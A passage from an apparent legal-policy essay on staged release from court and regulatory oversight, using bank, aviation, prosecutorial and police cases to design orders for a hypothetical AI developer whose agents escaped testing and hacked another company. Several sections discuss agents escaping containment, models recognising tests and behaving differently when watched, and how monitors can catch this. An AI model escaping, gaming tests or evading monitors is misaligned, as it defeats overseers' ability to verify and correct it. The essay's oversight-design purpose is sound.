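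Even an accurate indicator can improve while the underlying problem remains. The NRC found that, because of how operators calculate a plant's performance figures, the figures could return to normal before the operator had fixed the cause. Since 2023 the problem has counted against the plant until the plant passes an inspection, even if its figures have returned to normal. A judge should treat an AI developer's incident rate the same way and keep the relevant part of the order until the monitor has checked the repair.

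#### Behaving differently while watched

A company under oversight has good reason to be unusually careful. It might assign its best engineers to the activities the monitor checks, or postpone its riskiest experiments until the order ends. The record would then be accurate but would cover easier work than the company plans to do later, so it wouldn't help predict whether the company will relapse after release. The monitor can check for this by comparing the number and difficulty of risky runs before and during the order. If the company used to do 100 cyberattack tests a month and now does 10, a clean year is much weaker evidence, and the judge should ask why the number fell.

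A model that can spot a test creates a similar problem. If it recognises 60% of the runs as tests and never tries to escape in those, only the other 600 of the 1,500 runs are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of what it would do during ordinary work.

The monitor could disguise some tests as ordinary work and check whether the model behaves differently when a test is obvious. It could also vary how closely it watches the staff, while automatic logs record everything for it to read later. If the developer pauses suspicious runs just as quickly in weeks when the monitor seems absent, the judge has more reason to expect it to keep doing so after oversight ends.

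## Relaxing oversight in stages

In a staged release, the judge lifts the parts of an order one at a time, each on its own evidence. The evidence rarely becomes good enough to lift every part at once. For example, a developer may have finished its clean test runs while the monitor still has a repair to check. If the judge must keep or end the whole order, either every restriction stays because of that one repair or the developer leaves supervision with the repair unchecked.

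### Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, released Wells Fargo from a 2018 enforcement order in stages over eight years. Under pressure from sales quotas, employees had opened many accounts without customers' permission, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk.

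Wells Fargo consented to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) on 2 February 2018. The order capped the bank's assets, averaged over two quarters, at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit.

The bank also had to submit two plans within 60 days. One covered the board of directors, including how it would hold senior managers to account and make sure it learned of serious problems. The other covered the bank's systems for obeying the law and controlling operational risk, including tests of whether those systems worked.

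Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve would then carry out two reviews. An implementation review would check the improvements once the bank had adopted them. After the improvements had become part of daily business, an effectiveness review would check whether they worked and would last.

The Federal Reserve would lift its cap on Wells Fargo's growth once it had accepted both plans, the bank had put them into practice, and the implementation review had satisfied the regulator. No other review was required. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Bans Wells Fargo From Growing After Repeat Scandals* (2018) reported that officials said from the start that the cap could end before the rest of the order.

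| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation review finished | 30 September 2018 at the latest | Before the cap went in June 2025 |
| Asset cap lifted | None, but only after that review | 3 June 2025 |
| Effectiveness review finished and order ended | None | Order ended 5 March 2026 |

In 2018 the bank said in *CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway to enhance company's compliance* that it was confident it would satisfy the order. But the cap stayed in place for six years and eight months after the deadline for the implementation review. The Federal Reserve did not explain the delay in its announcements lifting the cap (2025) and ending the rest of the order (2026).

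Part of the problem for outsiders was that the conditions had no pass mark. The plans had to be "acceptable" and the review had to satisfy the regulator, so nobody else could tell how far the bank still had to go. David Zaring, who studies financial regulation at the Wharton School, called the handling of the cap "problematically untransparent" in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*

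It is also hard to know how much politics affected the timing. Wells Fargo has now exited all 12 enforcement actions it received in the 2010s, and National Mortgage News reported that most of those exits came after President Trump returned to office in 2025. But the Federal Reserve made its own assessment of the bank before lifting the cap, as well as reading the outside reviews. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, called the result "successful remediation to the required standard" and added that strong management, board oversight and strict supervision would have to continue.

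The nine months between the two releases gave the Federal Reserve a limited chance to see whether the improvements held up as the bank grew. By the end of 2025 the bank's assets had reached $2.08 trillion, only about 7% above the cap.

A court should be careful about copying the order of these steps for an AI developer. The Federal Reserve's conditions allowed the costliest restriction to be lifted on evidence that the repairs were in place, before the review of whether they would last. That is reasonable for a bank, which grows slowly enough for a supervisor to notice trouble and step in. An AI agent with internet access can break into another company's servers within hours, so the developer should have to show that its safeguards work before the court lifts a restriction that prevents such break-ins.

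### When a court can release part of an order

The Federal Reserve could write stages into its own order. In US federal courts, the main authority for staged release is *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), a Supreme Court case about the formerly segregated schools of DeKalb County, Georgia, which had been under a court order since 1969. When the county asked for release in 1986, the trial judge gave up control over the areas where it had done enough, such as assigning pupils to schools, but kept control over those where it had not, such as assigning teachers. An appeals court objected that the county had to comply in every area at once, for several years, before supervision of any of them could end.

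The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. A court may withdraw from "discrete categories" in which a school district has complied, according to the summary of the holding quoted in a later appeals court opinion on Justia. Education Week (1992) printed the passage that sets out what the judge should consider:

- whether the district has fully complied in the area that the court would leave;
- whether the court needs to keep control of that area to achieve compliance in another;
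- whether the district has shown a good-faith commitment to the whole order and to the law behind it.

For AI, the most useful question may be whether one area affects another. Suppose a developer has spent two years complying fully with its duty to keep logs. The monitor still needs those logs to check everything else, so the judge should leave the duty in force. Good faith also matters across the whole order, because a developer that lied about an escape has given the judge grounds to doubt its evidence on unrelated duties.

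The test for ending the whole order still applies after a partial release. The Ninth Circuit (2011) still described the "ultimate inquiry" as the two-part test from *Dowell*.

Like *Dowell*, *Freeman* concerned a public body, so a federal judge might not apply it to a company in the same way. A California judge would not need *Freeman*, because section 3424 already allows partial changes.

### Boeing's production cap

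On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, grounded 171 aircraft with the same design. On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance process that would let each aircraft return to service. An inspection could establish that an aircraft had all its bolts, but not that the factory would fit them to new aircraft. When it approved the process, the FAA also refused to let Boeing build the 737 MAX faster until the agency was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems.

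The limit was 38 aircraft a month. In February the FAA told Boeing to produce a plan for its factories within 90 days, along with measures of whether the plan was working. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists six:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills;
- hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants;
- parts shortages per day;
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly;
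- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves final assembly;
- quality faults found per aircraft after its final checks but before delivery.

Each measure has limits that trigger corrective action. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the measures had to be "in the green" before production rose above a certain level (Air Freight News, *Boeing must be 'in the green' before 737 Max cap is lifted*). In *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing*, Whitaker (2024) told senators that inspectors could validate Boeing's results and that the agency would also use its own measures.

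None of the six directly measures whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained a May 2024 Boeing survey in which only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. The FAA also planned to talk to employees, which could help fill this gap. An AI developer could likewise have excellent figures for escapes and alerts while its engineers felt unable to delay a launch.

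#### Raising the limit

The FAA raised the limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, and kept its other oversight unchanged. The earlier cap of 38 had been in place for 21 months, but Boeing had spent much of that time well below it because of investigations and a strike, according to *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Boeing reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025, so the FAA had just a few months of evidence about how the factory performed at that rate.

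The next step was an increase in 737 production to 47 aircraft a month. Boeing announced in May 2026 that it had passed a final FAA review (*737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says*, 2026). An FAA spokesperson supported the increase the same day, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. However, Shepardson and Catchpole date the approval to March in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*.

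Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected monthly production to reach 47 aircraft within a couple of months. In October he said that demonstrating performance at that rate was taking longer than expected, and moved the target for stable production to 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Boeing now plans to reach 52 in the second half of that year. Good results at 42 evidently did not guarantee good results at 47. Because Boeing was raising the rate in small steps, it found this out at five aircraft a month above the old limit rather than twenty.

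#### Returning the power to certify aircraft

The FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates on its behalf. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had withdrawn this power years before the door plug accident, in 2019 for the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and in 2022 for the 787, because of production faults.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said that this would free inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because, over eight months, quality findings had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued them.

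The trial compared the company with the regulator on similar aircraft. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults in their weeks. But they knew which weeks were theirs and could have been unusually careful, and the comparison could not reveal faults that both sides missed.

A court could test an AI developer's judgment before ending oversight. Suppose the order requires a monitor to approve each restart after a serious alert. For six months, the developer and the monitor could each decide every case without seeing the other's answer, and only the monitor's decision would count. The judge could then let the developer approve its own restarts if it had rarely chosen to restart a run that the monitor kept stopped. The monitor could add staged cases with known answers to find mistakes that both might make.

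### Which restrictions on an AI developer should go first?

An order against an AI developer might restrict the public release and internal use of its models, the scale of its training runs, and live internet access during training. It would probably also require the developer to report incidents and give a monitor access.

The threshold for keeping oversight, C/H, can be calculated separately for each restriction from its yearly cost (C) and the harm it prevents (H). The restrictions with the highest C/H should be lifted first. The table uses invented figures for a developer whose agents escaped during internal testing.

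| Restriction | Cost (C) | Harm prevented (H) | Lift when the chance of no cure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public release, on the developer's own servers** | $200 million | $500 million | 40% |
| **Internal use** | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| **Scale of training** | $90 million | $3 billion | 3% |
| **Live internet access in training** | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| **Reporting and monitor's access** | $2 million | $2 billion | 0.1% |

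Restrictions on **public release** should end first because they burden customers and do little to prevent another failure like this one, in which the agents escaped from a test rather than a product. The developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download. Permission to publish weights should therefore come much later.

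**Internal use** is riskier because employees may use more capable models than those on sale, with access to the company's code and fewer safeguards. But staff and monitors can watch this work closely, and clean test runs give fairly direct evidence about it.

The limit on training scale should rise in steps, as Boeing's production did. The old safeguards may not contain the first model above the old limit, so the monitor should examine that model before the developer trains a bigger one.

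The restriction on **live internet access** should be the last restriction on the models themselves to be lifted. Live access gives an agent a direct route to strangers' computers, and the developer can do much of the same training on saved copies of websites. Access can return in stages, starting with read-only access.

Reporting and the monitor's access should continue until all the other restrictions have ended. They burden the developer little, and without them the judge would have no reliable evidence for deciding whether to lift or restore those restrictions.

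This order would be wrong for other failures. If members of the public had used a model to help build a weapon, the restrictions on public release should be among the last to end. The developer might return the model to trusted customers first, as the US government allowed Anthropic to do with Mythos 5.

The figures also change as the release proceeds. An agent with internet access is more dangerous if nobody is monitoring it, so ending the monitor's access would raise H for every remaining restriction. The chance that a fault remains can also differ between restrictions. A judge might be 98% sure that the alerts work but only 70% sure that the repair to the internet connection worked. The judge should therefore redo the calculation before each step instead of setting a timetable at the start.

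A restriction can also prevent the monitor from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. An agent with no internet access has no chance to misuse it, so a clean record under the ban is weak evidence of how the agent would behave without the ban. The monitor can learn more by testing the agent on a realistic copy of the internet, but some uncertainty will remain until the developer allows real access on a small scale.

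### Does partial release remove the reason to finish?

A company may lose interest in meeting the remaining requirements once it has regained what it most wanted. After the Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap, for example, the bank could grow again whether or not it satisfied the remaining terms. An overseer might therefore prefer to keep every restriction in place until the company has finished all the required work.

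Wells Fargo did finish, nine months later. The remaining terms still gave it a reason to. A JPMorgan analyst quoted by National Mortgage News expected their end to reduce spending on lawyers and consultants and free up managers' time. This is only one case, and the bank may have done most of the work before the cap was lifted. But the earlier years also weaken the objection, because the bank missed the original deadline by more than six years despite an enormous incentive to finish quickly.

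Keeping every restriction in place until all repairs are finished can weaken the developer's incentive to make them. If it needs two more years to rebuild its test environments, it gains nothing until then from fixing its alert system this month. Under staged release, it benefits from each repair. Judges may also find it hard to keep a popular product off the market because of one unfinished repair, and may end the whole order too early.

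The objection identifies a real danger when the remaining work is difficult and the remaining restrictions burden the company little. The order can reduce this danger by tying each repair to a restriction that guards against the same fault and that the company wants lifted. If the developer has not repaired its internet gateway, its models should stay off the internet, however good its reports are. The order can also let the overseer respond to a lack of progress, as the Federal Reserve did when it kept the power to impose more limits on Wells Fargo if it was not satisfied with the bank's progress.

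Keeping an unrelated restriction purely as pressure is harder to justify. A judge could block a developer's products until it improved its record-keeping, and this might work, but customers would lose access to products that did not cause the problem. Under *Freeman*, the judge would at least have to explain why controlling one area was necessary to achieve compliance in another. The developer's repeated failure to obey could be a good reason, but a general wish for more bargaining power should not be enough.

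### A worked ruling

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. Its agents escaped from a test environment through a faulty internet gateway and broke into another company's servers. A court imposed five duties on Larkfield in a three-year injunction and appointed a monitor. Eighteen months after the monitor got full access, Larkfield asks the judge to end the whole order.

| Duty | Condition for ending it | Evidence after 18 months |
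|---|---|---|
| Let the monitor test every new model before public release | Three launches in a row in which the monitor finds no serious flaw that Larkfield missed | Four such launches, all on Larkfield's own servers |
| Keep agents away from internal systems that hold passwords or customer data | 1,500 clean test runs, including 600 on the newest model, after correction for missed escapes | 1,600 clean runs, including 700 on the newest model; monitoring caught 97 of 100 staged escapes |
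| Train no model with more computing power than the one that escaped | Safe handling of a clearly more capable model | None, because Larkfield has not been allowed to train one |
| Give no model live internet access in training or testing | The monitor's own test of the repaired gateway | Larkfield's tests only |
| Report every escape or attempted escape within 24 hours | 12 months without a late report | 22 of 23 reports on time; one was nine days late, seven months ago |

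Larkfield has the burden of proof because the three-year term has not ended. Larkfield has clearly not met every condition, so the judge refuses full release and considers each duty separately.

The late report comes first because it could affect all the other evidence. An agent doing routine coding had tried to open a restricted server, and an access control stopped it. The engineer on duty told a manager who was on holiday, and nobody told the monitor for nine days. The monitor read the messages, interviewed both employees and found no attempt to hide the incident. The judge concludes that Larkfield was careless but acted in good faith. If managers had held the report back until after a launch, the judge should have refused to relax any oversight, since much of the other evidence depends on Larkfield's honesty.

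**Oversight of public releases has ended, except for published weights.** Larkfield has more than met the condition. But it could have withdrawn any of the models in its four launches, so those launches don't show whether publishing a model's weights would be safe. The monitor must still test any model before Larkfield publishes its weights.

The judge ends oversight of internal use. Monitoring caught 97% of the staged escapes, so the judge counts the 1,600 clean runs as about 1,550 and the 700 on the newest model as about 680. Both totals are still high enough to pass. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 0.19% across all the models and 0.44% for the newest one. The attorney general points to the attempt to open the restricted server, but the safeguard worked, and the order requires only that agents be contained.

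The judge relaxes the limit on training scale by one step, allowing one training run with up to twice the old amount of computing power. Larkfield must show that it can handle a more capable model, which it can't do while the order prevents it from training one. Removing the limit entirely would assume that Larkfield can handle such a model. The monitor will test the new model before Larkfield gives it risky tools. If the model completes 600 clean runs, after the same correction, and Larkfield follows its own safety rules throughout, the limit ends.

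The judge keeps the restriction on internet access for now. The 1,600 clean runs don't show that the gateway is safe, because it was switched off during all of them. Larkfield's engineers say that the new gateway works, but they also trusted the old one. The monitor has not tested the new gateway because other work took longer than planned. That delay is not Larkfield's fault, so the judge gives the monitor 45 days to finish the test. If the gateway passes, Larkfield may let agents read websites on an approved list for three months. The judge will then decide on wider access.

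**The reporting duty stays in place for at least five more months.** If Larkfield files every report on time until then, it will have gone 12 months without a late one. The judge drops a monthly summary that repeats what the monitor can already see in the logs. The reporting duty and the monitor's access will continue after the five months if the training limit or the internet ban is still in force, because the judge will need current evidence to decide when to lift them.

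## Ending oversight for reasons other than a cure

The judge in Larkfield's case relaxed oversight only where the evidence allowed it. Many orders instead end because the overseer decides that they were a mistake, cost too much or no longer fit government policy, and nobody finds out whether the company has fixed the problem. Ending oversight for these reasons can still be justified.

### The order against Rytr

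Rytr sells an AI writing tool that used to include a feature for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, charged the company with breaking the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the complaint, the feature added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Hogan Lovells noted that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

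The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the feature was itself unfair. Rytr settled. In December 2024 the FTC banned it for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials, according to Inside Privacy. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it, and it relied on the public interest in this case.

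The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that supplying a tool for deception can be illegal if the supplier provides deceptive material, if the product is inherently deceptive, or if the supplier has reason to know that customers will use it to break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint fitted none of these situations. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the feature could be used honestly to draft a review for the customer to edit. They also found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the feature was likely to cause substantial harm.

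In the FTC's view, therefore, there was no violation to cure. It did not examine whether Rytr had changed its product or its habits.

There is a good case for the decision. Ferguson had raised the same legal objections in 2024, before the AI Action Plan existed, so he did not invent them to carry out the plan. A twenty-year ban is also long for a company that nobody had accused of writing a fake review that was published. The FTC also continued to act against fake reviews. About half an hour after announcing the decision, it said it had sent warning letters to ten other companies, according to Reed Smith.

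The FTC cited no new facts about Rytr and no new law when it ended its order against the company. The main change was in the commission's membership. Rytr agreed to its release, so nobody had to argue for keeping the order. A future majority could return to the old legal theory, which leaves other companies unsure what they may sell.

The decision would be a poor precedent for a developer whose agents had broken into someone else's servers. The FTC reasoned that the order unduly burdened innovation because Rytr had not broken the law. That reasoning would not apply to an order based on a real violation, even if the order was expensive. The AI Action Plan's instruction is not limited to orders with a legal flaw, but it covers only the FTC's own orders and would not affect a California injunction.

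### Glencore's early release

Prosecutors explained much less when they released the mining and commodities company Glencore from oversight. In May 2022 one Glencore company admitted using intermediaries to pay more than $100 million to officials in at least eight countries. Another pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate oil prices. The two companies agreed to pay about $770 million in criminal penalties, and each accepted a monitor for three years, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025).

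In March 2025 the Justice Department ended both Glencore monitorships 15 months early. In the oil-price case, prosecutors only filed a notice, *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). They wrote that they had "assessed the facts and circumstances" and were using their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement, and that Glencore consented, although its consent was not required. They did not mention the monitor's findings, the company's repairs or the cost. In the bribery case, they asked a New York judge to end the monitorship, and the judge granted the request the next day.

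Outsiders can't tell whether prosecutors released Glencore from monitoring 15 months early because its compliance had improved, because the monitors were expensive or because enforcement policy had changed. Glencore said that it had made significant progress on its compliance programme over two years. It had also paid $142 million for the two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). At that rate, the remaining 15 months would have cost about $89 million more. President Trump had paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law a month before the release.

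### The 2025 review of monitors

Glencore's release was part of a wider review ordered by Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general. Officials told monitors to stop work and asked them about their efforts and budgets. Companies and their monitors then met officials separately, and each could argue for or against continuing. Hearing both sides was sensible, but stopping the monitors first meant officials would get no new evidence while they decided.

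On 12 May 2025, two months after Glencore's monitorship ended, the head of the department's Criminal Division issued written rules on monitors. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) gives prosecutors four factors to consider before imposing a monitor. It also requires a cap on monitors' hourly rates, a budget for the whole monitorship, and prosecutors' approval of the estimated cost of each phase. The total cost must be in proportion to the crime and to the company's profits, size and risk. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year.

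In a companion memo, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025), Galeotti announced that the division had reviewed every existing monitorship to decide whether it was still necessary. He did not say what test the division had used. The four factors were written for imposing monitors, so they need adapting before anyone uses them to end a monitorship.

| Factor for imposing a monitor | Question to ask before ending one |
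|---|---|
| **Risk** that the company will commit another crime that seriously harms US interests | How far has the risk fallen, and would it rise again without the monitor? |
| **Other government oversight** that could do the job | Is another agency already checking the same controls, and did it miss the original failure? |
| **Compliance programme and culture** at the time of the settlement | What did the monitor find when it tested them? |
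| **Maturity of the controls**, including whether they have had time to prove themselves | Do they still work when the monitor isn't prompting the company? |

The last factor adapts best to an AI case because it already covers whether the company has tested its controls and whether they have been in place long enough to show results. The second could be misleading, since no federal agency routinely inspects what frontier developers do in their internal tests. Under the third, prosecutors also consider whether consultants the company hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. OpenAI could point to its four assessors, even though their contracts limit what they may examine.

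Prosecutors who impose a monitor must predict whether the company could reform without one. Two years later they shouldn't need to guess, because the monitor has observed the company from the inside. But if they apply the original factors unchanged, they can repeat the prediction and ignore what the monitor learned. The memorandum also requires a written explanation for imposing a monitor but not for removing one.

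Galeotti's companion memo lists separate factors for ending whole settlements early, including the time since the settlement, a substantial fall in the company's risk, the extent of its repairs, and whether it reported its own misconduct. These factors come closer to testing for a cure. But self-reporting is evidence of honesty before the settlement, and a company that promptly reports its misconduct may still repair nothing.

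#### Which monitors stayed

The department did keep the monitors at TD Bank, which had pleaded guilty to breaking a money-laundering law, and at Balfour Beatty Communities, a housing company that had defrauded the US military (Lynch and Prentice, 2025, *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty*). It later extended Balfour Beatty's monitorship to June 2026 to allow more time to test the company's controls (iTiger, *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*).

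The monitorship of NatWest Markets, a British bank's trading arm, ended in September 2025, a few months early. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) also lists ABB, Honeywell, Stericycle and Albemarle as companies whose settlements the US Justice Department ended early because they had met the terms. The department's Criminal Division imposed no new monitors in its 2025 settlements.

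Under its 2025 settlement over the 737 MAX, Boeing had to hire an "independent compliance consultant" instead of a monitor. Boeing helps write the consultant's work plan and can reject recommendations if it gives a reason. Glencore had to adopt its monitors' recommendations unless it could persuade prosecutors otherwise. If a consultant like Boeing's replaced an AI developer's monitor, the developer could say it was still under outside review, but the consultant would lack most of the monitor's power.

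### The abandoned police agreements

In May 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew from agreements to reform the police in Louisville and Minneapolis. It had negotiated both under President Biden, but no judge had yet entered either as a consent decree.

The U.S. Department of Justice opened its Louisville investigation after police killed Breonna Taylor, according to Louisville Public Media (2025). In December 2024, the department and the city proposed a 248-page decree. Judge Benjamin Beaton asked for basic facts, such as how often officers had shot people without justification, and the department refused to supply them. Its new leaders then asked him to dismiss the case, writing in the department's *Unopposed Motion to Dismiss and to Hold Proceedings in Abeyance* (2025) that they no longer had confidence in it and that the city planned to make nearly all the changes anyway. The city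 did not object, and Beaton dismissed the case on 31 December 2025.

Minneapolis objected, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice investigation*, but Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the case within six days. In his order, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, he complained that the proposed decree contained no figures on how often the police had broken the law. He also thought that the decree duplicated a 2023 agreement with the state's human rights department and that the city could better spend the monitor's $750,000 a year on hiring officers.

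#### What the judges could do

Beaton wrote in his opinion, published by FindLaw as *Order Granting the United States' Motion to Dismiss*, that a judge can refuse to enter a proposed decree that is unfair, inadequate, unreasonable or against the public interest, but has less power once the government wants to drop the case. The judge may set terms for the dismissal and consider whether it would be unfair to the defendant or, in rare cases, to other people. But courts grant such requests in all but the most exceptional cases. As the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Motion to Dismiss and to Hold Proceedings in Abeyance* (2025), a court can't force a plaintiff to pursue its claims.

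Both judges dismissed the cases "with prejudice", which means the department can't bring the same claims again, even under a new president. It could presumably still sue over new violations.

In Cleveland, the parties' agreement was not enough to end oversight once a court had entered a decree. In February 2026, the city and the Justice Department jointly asked to end their 2015 decree, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio (2026) refused. Judge Solomon Oliver called the request "premature" because the city had not yet shown enough sustained progress, according to the Cleveland Community Police Commission's *Judge Denies Motion to End Cleveland Consent Decree* (2026).

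California's case against OpenAI has not yet gone to trial. State procedure generally lets a plaintiff dismiss its own case before trial without the judge's permission, so Bonta or a successor could drop it. After a judgment, only the court could end any resulting order.

Beaton also pointed out that a judge needs to know how often the police were breaking the law when oversight began, to measure progress and decide when to hand back control. An order against an AI developer should likewise record how many times the developer's agents escaped and how many test runs there were. These figures would help a judge recognise a cure, and would make it harder for a later government to abandon the order by saying that nobody had ever shown a problem.

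Louisville has since adopted its own reform plan and hired a firm to check it, according to Louisville Public Media's *Judge tosses out federal police reform plan for Louisville* (2026). The city calls the firm's staff "monitors", but they are closer to independent assessors because no court order backs their work. Minneapolis lost one overseer but still has another, because its agreement with the state remains binding.

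### Are the reasons good enough?

**Cost** can be a good reason to end oversight of a company that isn't cured, since by the earlier formula the oversight may cost more than the harm it prevents. Glencore's monitors cost about $71 million a year, while the bribes it admitted averaged roughly $9 million a year. This comparison shows why someone should have done the calculation, but it doesn't prove that the monitors were a waste, because the harm from bribery is usually greater than the bribes and one monitor was dealing with price manipulation. Justice Department officials said in 2025 that monitors' value is "often outweighed by the costs they impose" (quoted in Clifford Chance, 2025), but this general claim doesn't settle any particular case. An overseer can also reduce the cost without ending the oversight, as Galeotti's budget rules allow.

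The department criticised "unrestrained monitors", according to Davis Polk (2025). A monitor hired to check whether agents can escape should not drift into reviewing a developer's hiring. If a monitor keeps expanding the task in this way, the natural remedy is to narrow the monitor's instructions or replace the monitor. Ending the oversight makes sense only if the useful part of the work is finished.

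A weak legal basis is a better reason, because no company should stay under an order for something lawful. But it can be hard to tell whether the basis was weak. In Louisville the department refused to give the judge its evidence and later cited the lack of evidence as a reason to stop. The Daily Herald quoted Kristen Clarke, who led the department's civil rights division under Biden, as saying the investigations had relied on data, body-camera footage and information from officers. If the department had shown the judge this material, he could have decided who was right.

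**A change of policy** is harder to judge. Voters are entitled to elect a government that wants less regulation, and Beaton worried about agreements that bind officials who have not yet taken office. But if every election can end an order, a company has a reason to delay its repairs until the next election. A new government can reasonably stop seeking certain kinds of orders, but it should need a stronger reason to cancel one that a company accepted in exchange for lighter punishment, because the company would keep the lighter punishment while the public lost part of what it got in return.

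Early endings also weaken deterrence. A company deciding how much to spend on safety will worry less about a three-year monitorship if it expects to serve only half of it. The effect is probably small for a single early ending and larger for a general policy, because other companies can plan around a policy.

When prosecutors keep their reasons for ending oversight secret, people may also suspect favouritism, because they can't tell a deserved release from a favour. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 and accepted two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department and one to the Treasury's financial crime agency. By September 2025 prosecutors were discussing whether to drop theirs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). In October President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. Reports in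 2026 alleged that more than $1 billion had moved through the exchange to wallets linked to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025. Binance disputed them and said it had found no sanctions violations, according to Unchained. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the department about "mounting allegations" of lax controls. None of this proves that Binance received special treatment.

Companies in similar positions may also get different results. TD Bank kept its monitor and Glencore did not, possibly for good reasons. For example, TD Bank's monitor had only recently started work, while Glencore's had been there for years. But the department did not publish its reasons for either decision, so TD Bank can't learn from Glencore's case what it must do to end its monitoring early.

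### How an outsider can tell the difference

| Sign | Suggests a cure | Suggests another reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | The overseer describes what failed and what now prevents it | The overseer cites cost, policy or a flaw in the original case, or gives no reason |
| **Monitor's role** | The monitor tested the repairs and reported on them | The monitor stopped before finishing, or nobody mentions its findings |
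| **Timing** | Release follows a test or a completed period of compliance | Release follows an election or a new policy |
| **Scope** | The overseer judged one company on its own record | The overseer reviewed many orders at once |
| **Language** | "The company has corrected the problem" | "The public interest", "sole discretion" or "no longer necessary" |

No sign proves that oversight ended for a reason other than a cure. A company can finish its repairs just after an election, as Wells Fargo may have done, and a review of many orders can find some companies that are ready to leave. The monitor's role is probably the most useful sign because it is the hardest to fake. On the public record, Glencore's release shows every sign, but prosecutors may simply have left out the evidence of a cure.

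### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to require written reasons. The FTC published six pages on its Rytr decision, so anyone who disagrees can identify the step they think is wrong, which nobody can do with the Glencore notice. An overseer that ends an order against an AI developer should state whether it found a cure, what evidence it used, and what the monitor had left to check. It can keep technical details secret, as with the monitor's reports.

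Court approval is stronger only if the judge has evidence to examine. The New York judge approved Glencore's release in a day. When the company and the government both want to end an order, neither will argue for keeping it, so the judge should hear from the monitor and invite someone else to make that argument. In OpenAI's case, that could be Hugging Face or another organisation whose systems the agents entered.

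The model clause for an AI developer could include an eighth paragraph:

8. **Other endings.** If the attorney general wants to end the order without proof of a cure, the attorney general must file the reasons publicly and give 60 days' notice. During that time the monitor keeps full access and files a final report. The court hears from the monitor and from anyone the original failure harmed, then decides whether the reasons justify ending the order. Its ruling must state that it has not found a cure.

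The final report matters even if the judge agrees to end the order, because it preserves what the monitor knew about unfinished repairs. That knowledge would otherwise be lost when the monitor's access ends. The last sentence of the clause would stop the developer from presenting a decision about cost or policy as proof that its agents are now under control.

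## What happens after release

A company released from oversight may fail again in the same way, even if a judge has found that it fixed the problem. No court has yet released an AI developer from years of supervision, so the evidence on repeat failures comes from nursing homes, schools, police departments and Boeing.

A failure after oversight ends has three possible explanations. The organisation may never have fixed its original problems. It may have fixed them but then lost good staff or money, and would have failed again under oversight too. Or it may have let its standards slip because nobody was checking any more, in which case ending oversight caused the failure.

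### Nursing homes

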